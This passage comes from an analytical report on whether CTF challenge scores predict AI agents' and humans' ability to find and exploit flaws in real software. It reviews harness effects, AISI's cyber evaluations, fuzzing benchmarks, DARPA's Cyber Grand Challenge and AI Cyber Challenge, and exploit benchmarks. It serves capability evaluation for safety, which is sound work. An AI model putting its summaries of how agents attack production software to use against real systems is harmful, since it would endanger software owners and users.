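A score can also fail to generalize because someone else runs the agent differently. Bouchari and colleagues tested GPT-5 with three harnesses. The simplest had one agent do everything, the second added an evaluator that checked each proposed action, and the third also added a planner. The table shows how the score out of 30 depends on what counts as success.

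| Harness | Solved at least once in three runs | Average per run | Solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 19 (63%) | 15.0 (50%) | 12 (40%) |
| With evaluator | 19 (63%) | 16.7 (56%) | 14 (47%) |
| With evaluator and planner | 19 (63%) | 17.7 (59%) | 16 (53%) |

The better harnesses solved challenges more consistently, but they didn't increase the number solved at least once. The model made a bigger difference. With the simplest harness, GPT-5 solved 19 challenges at least once, while GPT-4.1 solved only nine.

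If an agent has the same chance p of solving every challenge and its attempts are independent, the share it solves at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the single agent, with p = 0.5 and k = 3, that would be 88%. It actually solved 63%, because some challenges were easy for it and others were beyond it. A score from one attempt therefore can't be converted reliably into a score from several. Which score is more useful depends on who is using the agent, since an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, while a company testing its own systems needs consistent results.

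Budget limits can make a score understate an agent's ability. In Lee and colleagues' runs on the old challenges, 45% of failed attempts ended because they had reached a cost limit of about three dollars. Another 30% stalled, for instance because the agent opened a program that never returned control. The agent decided to give up in only a quarter of failures. Many of the other attempts might have failed anyway, but they all count in the score as challenges the agent couldn't solve.

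Even the same model and harness can produce very different results. Shao, Rani and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with D-CIPHER on the 50 CTFTiny challenges, and it solved 32 with one attempt at each. Lee and colleagues ran the same combination on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, the source of CTFTiny, and it solved only 23 with up to three attempts at each. Lee and colleagues left out some of the original challenges, but the gap probably comes mostly from how the two groups ran the agent.

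Small changes to the test environment can also affect scores. Zhuo and colleagues varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts without changing the underlying puzzles. Over four attempts, one model solved 211 different challenges with these changes and 169 without them. Some of the gain may have come from changes that accidentally fixed faulty set-ups.

Government evaluators use much larger token budgets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives limits of 2.5 million tokens per attempt for easier CTF tasks, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for cyber ranges. On the ranges, the model was still improving at the limit. A score is therefore best read as the success rate at a stated budget, and an attacker with more money might do better.

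### When every model gets full marks

Benchmarks stop separating models once most of them solve nearly everything. An agent that fails 3% of challenges still has a 30% chance of a perfect score on a set of 40 (0.97⁴⁰), so two agents with perfect scores may differ in ability, and the benchmark can't show which is better. Challenges that every model fails don't help rank them either. To separate agents, CTFTiny uses challenges that some of 12 earlier agent set-ups had solved and others hadn't. Seven models' scores on it ranged from 8% to 76%. But because the challenges were selected this way, a score of 76% doesn't mean that the agent would solve about three-quarters of the next contest.

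Models now saturate CTF tasks quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTF tasks before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time (68.6% in AISI's comparison with GPT-5.5). AISI concluded that environments without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models. Harder formats can saturate just as fast, as AISI's most difficult cyber range did.

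Contests for people have the same problem. When several teams solve every challenge, as at BSidesSF, speed decides the winner. Include Security observes that this rewards teams that can pay for more agents and faster computers, so the ranking partly reflects their budgets.

Organisers can respond by writing harder challenges, but the kind of difficulty affects what the score means. Experienced players told Include Security that models struggle with "guessy" puzzles, in which the solver has to work out what the writer was thinking. Adding more of those would lower scores without making them a better measure of exploitation. The players also said models struggle when a challenge requires detailed study of badly documented software. People who attack production software often have to do this, so adding such challenges would make the test both harder and more relevant.

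## Whether competition success predicts security work in people

Employers were drawing conclusions from CTF results long before AI developers. The US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook have all run contests to find and recruit talent, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). A recruiter who hires a contest winner is inferring from puzzle results how well that person will work on real systems, much as an AI evaluator does with a model. For people, researchers could check this inference against their later careers.

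A strict test would follow a few hundred players for some years to see whether the high scorers did better at security work, which is predictive validation in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. Nobody appears to have published such a study, whether the outcome is newly reported vulnerabilities, bug bounty income or managers' ratings. Existing studies mostly compare contest results with players' confidence or course marks.

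### What former competitors report

In *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, Wee, Bashir and Memon surveyed people who had played in CSAW, the contest that supplied the challenges for NYU CTF Bench. They received 195 usable replies, 88 of them from people working in cybersecurity. Respondents rated their confidence in 20 security tasks, such as reverse engineering and setting up firewalls, and reported their contest score from the online scoreboard. Those with security jobs also rated their job satisfaction and how well they fitted their organisation.

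Confidence correlated .24 with contest score, .32 with job satisfaction and .37 with fit. It's tempting to conclude that good competitors do well at work, but the survey reports no correlation between contest scores and either job measure. The other correlations can't fill the gap. If confidence correlates .24 with score and .37 with fit, the correlation between score and fit could be anywhere in the range

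.24 × .37 ± √((1 − .24²)(1 − .37²)) ≈ .09 ± .90,

or from −.81 to .99. Satisfaction and fit are also poor substitutes for performance, since people can enjoy jobs that they do badly.

Contest scores also usually belong to teams, so a high score may be mostly a teammate's work. The average CSAW team in the survey had five members and the largest had 43. In attack-and-defence contests, the ranking also mixes exploitation with other skills. Yam (2016), in *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance*, analysed network traffic and scoring data from one DEF CON final. Teams that stole more flags tended to finish higher, but so did teams that kept their own services running. Some teams also captured their opponents' exploits from the network and reused them. A recruiter who sees only the final ranking can't tell which team member found a flaw, or whether the team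 found it itself.

In a 2014 presentation, the National Cyber League, an American student competition, described a project to map contest tasks onto a model of what security testers do at work. This content validation can show that a contest covers relevant tasks, but not that its winners will perform them well in a job. The presentation listed the "opportunity to identify talent" as part of what was known about competitions, but it included no data on how competitors performed at work.

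### Flags compared with course marks

Teachers can more easily compare flags with another outcome, because they already mark their students' work. Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues at The Hague University of Applied Sciences studied two groups that played the same three-day contest. Their report, *Effectiveness of CTF education* (2022), which the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre hosts, concluded that a CTF can serve as an assessment in the same way as a written exam, since both record whether someone gave the right answer. The researchers had no job outcomes to compare with the scores.

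Only 36 participants agreed to take part in the research, too few for the statistical analysis the researchers wanted. Some self-described "average" players outperformed "experienced" ones, and two people who said it was their first CTF solved many of the challenges. Self-reported experience looks like a poor substitute for a score. The scores were also uncertain, because several students could have worked together from one account.

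*An Offline Capture The Flag-Style Virtual Machine* (Chothia and Novakovic, 2015) has better data. Students in three security courses at the University of Birmingham had to capture flags and explain in writing how they did it. The table shows the correlation between the number of flags they captured, weighted for difficulty, and their marks for the written work.

| Course | All students | Marks below 70 | Marks of 70 or more |
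|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2014 | .92 | .91 | .37 |
| Autumn 2014 | .84 | .82 | .22 |
| Spring 2015 | .93 | .90 | .68 |

These are very high correlations for a whole class. In the spring 2014 course, marking by flags alone would have changed marks by an average of only 1.5 points out of 100. However, the written answers covered the same exercises as the flags, and the markers could see which flags each student had submitted, which probably raised the correlation. The marks also measure success on a course designed around the challenges, so they provide little evidence about how students would do on unfamiliar software.

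Flags were much worse at separating the best students from one another. Chothia and Novakovic attribute this to differences in understanding. In the reverse engineering exercise, some students found vulnerabilities by trial and error, while the best could explain exactly how the program worked. Some of the best written answers came from students who had missed flags elsewhere in the exercise. Understanding the program matters to an employer who needs someone to repair a flaw. It may matter less in judging an attacker, because an exploit found by trial and error still works.

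### Evidence from real code and reported flaws

A pilot study at Dropbox, the file-storage company, came closer to testing performance on production software. Votipka, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a Field Study on the Impact of Hacking Competitions*, tested employees before and after a week-long CTF. Participants looked for four known vulnerabilities in a copy of the company's codebase and wrote a secure program in separate parts of the test.

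Participants with above-average CTF scores also improved more than average on the test. But only seven people took it, and the study was designed to find out whether playing CTFs teaches developers anything, so it compared CTF scores with improvement rather than ability. One participant got full marks both times and so couldn't improve, although an employer looking for someone to find flaws would presumably want that person most. A larger study could instead compare CTF scores with the number of vulnerabilities each person found.

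Some contest winners do find flaws in real products. Eugenio Benincasa traces Chinese contest teams' submissions to the bug bounty programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android in *From World Champions to State Assets*, published by War on the Rocks. His *From Vegas to Chengdu* (2024) examines the same links between contests, bounties and state hacking. It found that China's recent discoveries of vulnerabilities depend heavily on "a handful" of researchers, according to Lawfare's summary in *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers*.

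This is the closest published work to a comparison of contest rank with reported flaws, but it falls far short of predictive validation. It starts with prominent teams, so it doesn't show how many other competitors did well and then reported nothing. Some of the contests also required exploits for real products. At the 2021 Tianfu Cup in Chengdu, participants demonstrated 30 exploits against major American software. If someone who wins such a contest later reports flaws in similar products, that is little evidence that success on small programs with planted flaws predicts the same thing.

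Bounty records would be hard to use even in a better study. Only a small fraction of bug hunters find many bugs, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023). A correlation across 200 hunters might therefore depend on the contest scores of five or ten of them. The most productive hunters also tend to get more attention from the bounty industry. If contest fame brings similar attention, winners could earn more partly because they are well known.

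### Why studying successful applicants hides a correlation

Most employers can measure job performance only among the people they hired. If they hired only high scorers, their employees' scores will be similar and will usually correlate less with performance than scores would among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Height, for example, is a better guide to basketball ability among all adults than among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall.

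If the employer selected people on the test score itself, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

R = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²),

where r is the correlation among those selected and k is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people selected. Suppose contest scores correlate .30 with job ratings among a company's staff, and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much as the staff's. Then

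R = (1.5 × .30) / √(1 − .30² + 1.5² × .30²) = .45 / 1.055 ≈ .43.

After the correction, the contest explains about 18% of the variance in job ratings, up from 9%. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and predictions are equally accurate at all scores. It can't correct for a bad outcome measure. If the job ratings mostly reflect how well people get on with their manager, the corrected figure will too.

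Range restriction also affects the Birmingham results, because students with marks of 70 or more differ less than the class as a whole. Suppose the whole class's marks varied three times as much as the top group's. Restriction alone would then lower the correlations of .92, .84 and .93 to about .62, .46 and .64. The actual correlations in the top group were .37, .22 and .68, so restriction would explain the drop in 2015 but only part of the larger drops in the two 2014 courses. The 2015 course had no reverse engineering exercise and didn't ask students to suggest repairs, which fits the view that flags don't fully measure the deeper understanding those tasks require.

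Selection can even make a useful test look harmful. In 2015, Peter Norvig of Google said that winning programming contests had been a negative factor for performance at the company. *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (2017) traces the remark to a machine learning model that a Google team built in the mid-2000s to find what predicted good performance among employees. Norvig suggested that contest winners were used to solving a problem fast and moving on to the next. The same could be true of CTF players, but the result at Google may have come from how the company selected its employees rather than from contest winners' habits.

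*Berkson’s paradox* (2015) illustrates how selection can produce a negative correlation, using a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on jobs, and accepts those whose scores add up to at least 150. If the two scores are unrelated and evenly spread among applicants, their correlation among those accepted is −.50, because anyone with a weak contest score must have a strong job score to get in. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* (2015) points out that the correlation can be negative among those selected even if contest ability and job performance are positively correlated among all applicants. A security company that compared its own CTF winners with its other staff could mistake this effect of selection for a relationship that holds among all applicants.

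### The Swedish Armed Forces test

*Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (Lif, Sommestad et al., 2022) is the nearest thing to a proper predictive study, but it evaluates a multiple-choice exam rather than a CTF. The three-hour exam, designed for choosing conscripts to train as cyber soldiers, has 36 questions on computer knowledge and 38 on abilities such as reasoning, mathematics and spotting errors. Sixty-two candidates took it. The military selected 30 of them, and 27 finished the training about a year later. The candidates also took a practical cyber test, which is perhaps closer to a CTF, but the study doesn't cover it.

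Internal consistency, which is how similar the results from a test's different questions are, was .79 for the knowledge questions and .86 for the ability questions. When the 27 conscripts repeated the test about 15 months later, their two sets of scores correlated at .60. Lif and colleagues call this mediocre and suspect that guessing and outside factors such as sleep affected the results. The training may also have helped some conscripts more than others.

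The researchers then compared test scores with scores on the training courses.

| Predictor | Correlation with course scores | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| General ability test | .22 | 5% |
| Cyber test, all questions | .52 | 27% |
| Cyber test, ability questions only | .61 | 37% |
| Cyber test, knowledge questions only | .12 | 1% |

The military had already used the general ability test to select candidates, so the test's low correlation here understates how well it predicts. Its scores varied 2.25 times as much among all conscripts as among the 27. Correcting for this raises the correlation from .22 to .45, so that the test explains 20% of the variance. Adding the cyber test raises this to 34% under a cautious correction for that test's own restricted range, or to between 28% and 55% under other assumptions about that range.

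With only 27 people, the 95% confidence interval for the cyber test's correlation of .52 runs from about .17 to .75, and correcting for range restriction doesn't remove that uncertainty. The correlation is also with performance in a course rather than in operations. Lif and colleagues note that academic courses depend heavily on general intelligence, and that knowledge might better predict superiors' ratings or performance in exercises.

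Dreibelbis (2019) compared superiors' ratings of 139 people in cybersecurity roles with 12 possible predictors. Learning orientation correlated .32 with the ratings and conscientiousness .30, but technical knowledge had no statistically significant relationship with them. Everyone in the study already worked in the field, so their range of knowledge may have been too narrow to show its value.

A CTF is closer to the job than a multiple-choice exam, so it might predict performance better. A 1998 review that Lif and colleagues cite found that work samples, in which applicants perform part of the job, were the best single predictor of job performance ratings (.54). Later estimates are lower, and a CTF leaves out much of the job.

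A new test also has to add to what employers already know. The US Air Force's Cyber Test correlated .64 with military students' grades, but the general Armed Forces Qualification Test correlated .73. Using both improved the prediction by only about .05. A CTF score could predict performance well and still add little to a general ability test.

### Why the link may not transfer to LLM agents

If a large study found that CTF scores strongly predict people's success at attacking production software, part of the reason would probably be that the relevant skills develop together. Someone who is good at CTFs has usually spent years programming, reading documentation and persisting when the first idea fails, which also helps with real software. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) found some evidence of related skills in contests where teams wrote programs and attacked other teams' programs. Attacking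 teams that had also qualified as builders found more security bugs than those that hadn't.

A person's CTF score can be evidence of skills that the contest doesn't test, because human players gain other experience while learning to solve the challenges. This may not be true of an LLM agent, because a developer can train it on thousands of CTF solutions without giving it that experience. The agent might solve difficult puzzles but lose track of its work in a large codebase. It might also be better at real attacks than a person with the same score, since it can read code much faster and try many more approaches.

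Even if CTF scores predict success among both people and agents, the same score may correspond to different success rates in each group. Suppose people who solve 40% of a set of challenges exploit 10% of a set of production targets, and people who solve 80% exploit 30%. Agents with the same scores might exploit 1% and 5%, or 40% and 60%. Higher scores would predict more exploits in every case, but forecasts for agents based on the human figures would be badly wrong. A safety team usually needs to know how much an agent can do, as well as whether it can do more than another agent.

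Uneven skills may be less of a problem if models have a strong general factor of their own, meaning that a model that is better at one task tends to be better at most others. The overlap that Desai and colleagues found between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks suggests this. If the same holds for security tasks, CTF scores could predict real exploitation well even though models acquire their skills differently from people. But a general programming benchmark might then predict it equally well, just as the Air Force's general test did at least as well as its specialised one.

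The general factor may also look stronger than it is among the newest models, where it matters most. Researchers often compare old, small models with new, large ones. Such large differences in ability raise the correlation, whereas range restriction lowers it. Suppose CTF scores and real exploitation correlate .90 across such a mixed group, and the CTF scores of the newest models vary only a quarter as much. By the same formula, the correlation among the newest models would be about .46. A developer deciding which of several frontier models needs the strongest safeguards would have to rely on the lower correlation.

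## What happened when automated tools moved from planted bugs to real ones

Nobody appears to have followed contest players into their careers, but researchers have done something similar with automated bug-finding tools. They can run the same tool on planted bugs and then on real ones, with an equal budget and no change in the tool's ability. This work predates LLM agents and is the most direct earlier evidence on how well results from contrived tests carry over to production software. Most of it concerns finding bugs, only some of which are vulnerabilities, rather than exploiting them.

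### Bugs inserted by machine

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs until it fails, usually by crashing. A modern fuzzer typically starts from a valid input, such as an image file, changes it at random, and keeps the versions that make the program run new parts of its code.

Researchers need programs with known bugs to compare fuzzers, and such programs used to be scarce. LAVA, a tool from 2016, writes bugs into existing programs automatically. It looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses, then adds code that corrupts memory when those parts match a particular number. LAVA-M, a set of four small Unix utilities with more than 2,000 bugs planted by LAVA, became a popular benchmark.

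*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) warned that planted bugs may not resemble those in real software. The LAVA paper had said that its bugs still needed to be more realistic. Fairly simple techniques could already find every bug in the LAVA-M benchmark because the bugs follow a simple pattern.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on LAVA-M and on 16 targets from Rode0day, a bug-finding contest that mostly uses LAVA's bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, found only 15 of 861 planted bugs in its 24-hour runs. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each program's code, it found 655. The list included many of the numbers that trigger the planted bugs, so AFL only had to try them. The improvement came from the way LAVA builds its bugs, so it is little evidence that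 AFL had become better at finding real ones.

Newer versions of LAVA use harder triggers, such as three values that must satisfy an equation. Some fuzzers made the equation easy to solve by setting some of the values to zero or one.

The Rode0day programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported, but the fuzzers found none of them. This was partly because of how the researchers set up the test. Most of the real bugs corrupt memory without causing an obvious crash, and the researchers hadn't switched on the tool that detects such errors. In tcpdump, which analyses network traffic, 17 of the bugs can be triggered only with command-line options that the test didn't use.

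The location of the bugs probably mattered too. LAVA can plant a bug only along a path that the program follows with a sample input, so its bugs end up close to code that is easy to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. The real bugs were often much further away. In the database engine SQLite, the inputs that set off the known bugs ran 10,454 blocks of code, 3,507 of which no fuzzer reached. Developers had already fuzzed some of these programs for years, which removes the bugs that are easiest to reach.

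These results show that the planted bugs were easier to find than the real ones, but not whether scores on planted bugs help in choosing between fuzzers. Every fuzzer scored zero on the real bugs, so there was no second ranking to compare with the first. Bundt and colleagues recommend improving planted bugs rather than abandoning them, for instance by placing them further from easily reached code.

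### Real bugs put back into current software

Magma, a benchmark first released in 2020, uses real bugs instead. It takes bugs that developers have already fixed and puts them back into recent versions of the programs. For each bug, an added check records whether a fuzzer has reached the faulty code and whether its input has met the conditions for the fault. A bug therefore counts as triggered even if the program doesn't crash, which avoids one of the problems in the Rode0day experiment.

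The 2025 version contains 127 bugs in nine programs. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers on it in 24-hour campaigns. Together the fuzzers reached 77 of the bugs and triggered 43, or 34% of the total. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. Fuzzers can evidently find real bugs when the test is set up to detect them, and a test with real bugs can also distinguish better fuzzers from worse ones. The 34% is still far below the 76% of planted bugs that AFL found with its list of constants, although the programs and fuzzers differ too much for a precise comparison.

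A benchmark of real bugs takes a lot of work to maintain. By 2025, 57 of the 138 bugs in the previous version no longer worked because the software had changed, and the team had to repair or retire them. Bundt and colleagues point out that known bugs may also favour tools similar to the ones that found them.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Fuzzer benchmarks require a tool only to trigger a bug. The Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in August 2016, also required exploits. Seven automated systems played 96 rounds of attack-and-defence against one another, according to *Cyber Grand Challenge*, Lunge Technology's archive of the event. They had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, exploit them in their opponents' copies and repair their own.

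DARPA had the programs written for DECREE, a simplified operating system based on Linux. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, explain that the programs had no access to files, threads or several other features that ordinary software relies on. This let competitors concentrate on analysing programs instead of modelling the quirks of an operating system. Goodman and Dinaburg still consider the programs real software, because they behave in complex ways and contain some vulnerabilities that their authors didn't know about.

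Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won even though it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds, according to fuzyll (2016) in *the only winning move*. This was possible partly because the score covered much more than exploitation. Brumley (2018), ForAllSecure's chief executive, says in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, a team might do better to keep running the flawed version. A high score therefore reflected good judgement about when to leave software alone, as well as skill at breaking it.

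Mayhem then played against 14 of the best human teams in the DEF CON final. The organisers had switched that year's contest to DECREE programs and the machine contest's format, so the humans had to adapt rather than Mayhem (LegitBS, *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*, 2016). Mayhem still came last with 72,047 points, compared with 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, PPP (LegitBS, 2016). Mike Walker, who ran the machine contest, had said that any result except last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

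The two contests used similar software but differed in difficulty. A PPP member who had also worked on the machine contest recalled that the machine contest had about 100 programs, mostly easy or medium, while the human final had a dozen or fewer, all very hard (Vamosi, in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*). Winning the machine contest poorly predicted performance in the human final, even though both used the same operating system. In Kane's terms, this is a generalization problem, and it appeared between two contests, before any test on production software.

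Mayhem was also more capable than its last-place finish suggested. The organisers' network data had the sender and receiver swapped. Human teams noticed and corrected this, but Mayhem couldn't interpret the data until one of its developers spent much of a night fixing the problem. At one point Mayhem exploited a bug that PPP's players had found but considered very awkward to exploit.

### What the contest systems did with real software

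Brumley reports that Mayhem analysed 37,391 Debian Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs. It produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, about one for every 55 bugs, so a count of bugs would be a very poor estimate of the number of working exploits. Some of the 250 may have been of little use to an attacker, since a shell is valuable only if it gives someone access they didn't already have. The study shows that a system good at contest programs could exploit at least some real ones. It can't show that the contest result predicted anything, because it probably took place before the contest, though Brumley doesn't date it.

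Mayhem later found flaws in OpenWRT, which runs on millions of network devices, and in the control software of a passenger aircraft, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. Cloudflare and the US military adopted Mayhem. According to Wired's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*, Mayhem wasn't sophisticated enough to replace human bug finders completely.

The security company Trail of Bits had a harder time moving its system, Cyberdyne, to ordinary software. Cyberdyne had found the second-most bugs in the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, but it only worked on DECREE programs. The company converted Linux programs to DECREE rather than rebuild Cyberdyne. People had to adjust how each program was built, imitate Linux features that DECREE lacked, and write small programs that passed input to the code under test. A contest score reflects little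 of this work, because organisers supply programs that are ready to analyse.

In August 2016, Cyberdyne audited zlib, a widely used compression library, and found no new memory errors. Goodman and Dinaburg had expected this because many people had already inspected the code. The result is weak evidence about Cyberdyne's ability, since there may have been nothing to find. It is also limited evidence that zlib is free of memory errors, because the tests ran only 44% of the lines in the file that does most of the compression work.

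### Detectors that learned the wrong clues

Other researchers trained neural networks to label code as vulnerable or safe. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, tested several of these detectors on code from the Chromium browser and Debian, and found that their performance dropped by more than half. The earlier datasets contained many near-copies of the same code, so detectors could do well on test examples that resembled their training examples. The detectors had also learned to rely on details that don't affect whether code is safe, such as variable names.

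An even larger drop followed in 2024, when Ding, Fu and colleagues introduced a dataset called PrimeVul in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the flawed functions and most of its alarms are right. If P is the share of alarms that are right and R is the share of flawed functions found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

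A language model with seven billion parameters scored an F1 of 68% on an older dataset, BigVul, but 3% on PrimeVul. BigVul also consisted of code from real projects, so artificial code can't explain the difference, and a test that uses real code can still greatly overstate how well a tool works. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed duplicates, used stricter rules for deciding which functions were vulnerable, and tested models on newer code than the models had trained on. They also kept safe functions far more common than flawed ones, as they are in practice, so false alarms lower the score much more.

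These detectors are now badly outdated, and unlike CTF agents, they labelled code without running it or trying to exploit it, so their low scores are not evidence that current agents fail on real software. The scores are still a reason to check a test for duplicates, wrong labels and irrelevant clues before trusting a high score.

### Planted and unknown flaws in the same projects

All these comparisons are limited because the planted and real bugs usually came from different programs or tests. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, largely avoided this problem. In the final, seven automated systems searched copies of real open-source projects for flaws and tried to repair them. The systems combined language models with fuzzing and other kinds of program analysis and ran for about 143 hours without human help.

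*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the organisers' records. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Experts had planted all but a few of the 63 known flaws, mostly newly written versions of old bugs, so that language models couldn't have seen them in training. The rest were genuine flaws that the organisers discovered while preparing the challenges. Eight of the 48 scored challenges had nothing planted in them. Systems could also earn points for real flaws that nobody had known about (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

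DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results at the time of the event. Zhang, Park and colleagues later reported a higher count of real flaws, probably because the organisers confirmed more of them after the announcement.

| | Planted flaws | Previously unknown flaws, DARPA's count | Previously unknown flaws, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
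| Present in the code | 63 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Found | 54 (86%) | 18 | 25 |
| Patched | 43 (68%) | 11 | 12 |

Each of the seven systems found at least one previously unknown flaw, so they could do more than recognise planted bugs. This is much stronger evidence of transfer than anything from LAVA-M. The systems had also improved greatly since the semifinal a year earlier, when they found 22 planted flaws and only one real one, in SQLite (DARPA, 2024).

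The final can't show how success on planted flaws compares with success on real ones, because nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed. The 25 they found could be most of the flaws in those projects or a tiny fraction. The overlap between systems' findings would allow a rough estimate of the total. If two systems working independently each found ten flaws, and five were the same, the total would be about 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. But both systems would tend to find the easier flaws, so the true total would probably be higher.

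Repairs are easier to compare, because the number of flaws found is known. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, but only 61% of the real ones in DARPA's count and 48% in the later count. The gap was largest for software written in C. By the time of the announcement, the systems had found six real flaws in C projects and patched none, while in Java projects they had found 12 and patched 11 (DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*). On planted flaws, they did about equally well in the two languages. The difference may not be typical, because there were only six real C flaws, but a forecast based on the planted flaws would have been wrong.

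Some of the planted flaws were also easy. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, on the affected parts of each project and found 34 of the 63. The organisers had intended some of these to test repair rather than discovery. A few others were what the researchers call "CTF-style backdoors", which had the word "flag" in the code and only needed deleting. A planted flaw can look artificial even in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

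The organisers pointed the systems to recent code changes, each between 163 and 1,407 lines long, that contained nearly half of the planted flaws (30). Developers check new changes this way, so the task is realistic for a defender, but it is less realistic for an attacker who has to choose where to look in millions of lines. These changes contained 15 of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and ordinary fuzzing missed.

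### Why the final ranking is hard to interpret

Seven systems are too few to show reliably whether those that find more planted flaws also find more real ones, since a correlation would have to be above about .75 to be statistically significant. Breakdowns would also distort the result, because a system that crashed halfway through would find fewer flaws of both kinds. That would produce a correlation even if finding planted flaws and finding real ones were unrelated abilities.

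Breakdowns affected the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. One challenge, based on the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably disabled the systems of Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, which had both been competitive until then. Zhang, Park and colleagues conclude that a high score is some evidence of ability, but a low score could result from a lack of ability, an outage or a poor strategy.

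Patches were also hard to assess. The researchers gave the same flaws to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and to a simple patching agent taken from Team Atlanta's system. They reviewed by hand the patches that passed every automatic test, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the patching agent's 57. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The contest's organisers also checked patches by hand, so its official counts should be more reliable than counts based on automatic tests alone.

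After the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that had existed only for the contest. They moved Team Atlanta's system to a new platform, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects.

DARPA also offered prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, Cybersecurity Dive reports. They had modified their tools to look for real flaws instead of planted ones, so the results partly reflect those changes. The count leaves out how many projects the teams searched without finding anything, and like the contest itself, it mostly measures discovery and repair. In the final, a system could prove that a flaw existed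 by making the program crash, which is often much easier than writing an exploit that gives an attacker control.

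## Whether challenge scores predict exploitation of known flaws in real software

Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, several newer benchmarks test exploitation. They have LLM agents attack real software that has a known flaw. These tasks are about halfway between a CTF challenge and an attack on unfamiliar production software, because the code is real but the agent knows that a flaw exists and usually gets some help locating it.

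### What the benchmarks provide and demand

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) are the two largest sets. *CVE-Bench* and *ExploitBench* are much smaller. The table also includes *HackWorld* (Ren and colleagues).

| Benchmark | Targets | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | A running application, sometimes with a description of the flaw | Any one of eight harmful effects |
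| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects | Source code and a description | A crash that the official repair prevents |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | A flag captured by exploiting that flaw |
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | Source code, a description and the official repair | Up to 16 graded steps |
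| HackWorld | 36 web applications | Access through a screen, with security tools | A flag |

CVE-Bench gives the agent the flaw's public description in the "one-day" setting, but the agent has to find the flaw itself in the "zero-day" setting. The name "zero-day" is misleading because the flaws became public in mid-2024, and a newer model may have been trained on descriptions of them. The eight effects include logging in as the administrator, changing the database and making the site unavailable. Researchers needed between 5 and 24 hours per flaw to set up the application and reproduce an exploit, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 40 flaws.

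CyberGym could be much larger because Google's fuzzing service had already found the flaws and saved an input that triggers each one. The agent must write its own input from the flaw's description. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a later version with 920 flaws that covers finding, triggering and repairing them.

ExploitGym gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, which is where CyberGym's tasks end. The agent has to turn that input into an exploit that runs unauthorised code on the target and reads a flag. A second AI agent checks whether the exploit used the intended flaw. On 58 exploits that experts labelled themselves, one such judge's labels matched theirs every time and another's matched 56 times.

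HackWorld's applications span seven programming languages, but they are all CTF challenges, so a score on them can't show whether CTF scores predict performance on other kinds of tasks.

### Triggering a flaw and exploiting it

An agent triggers a flaw when it makes the program go wrong, usually by crashing it. Exploiting the flaw is harder because the agent has to control what the program does next.

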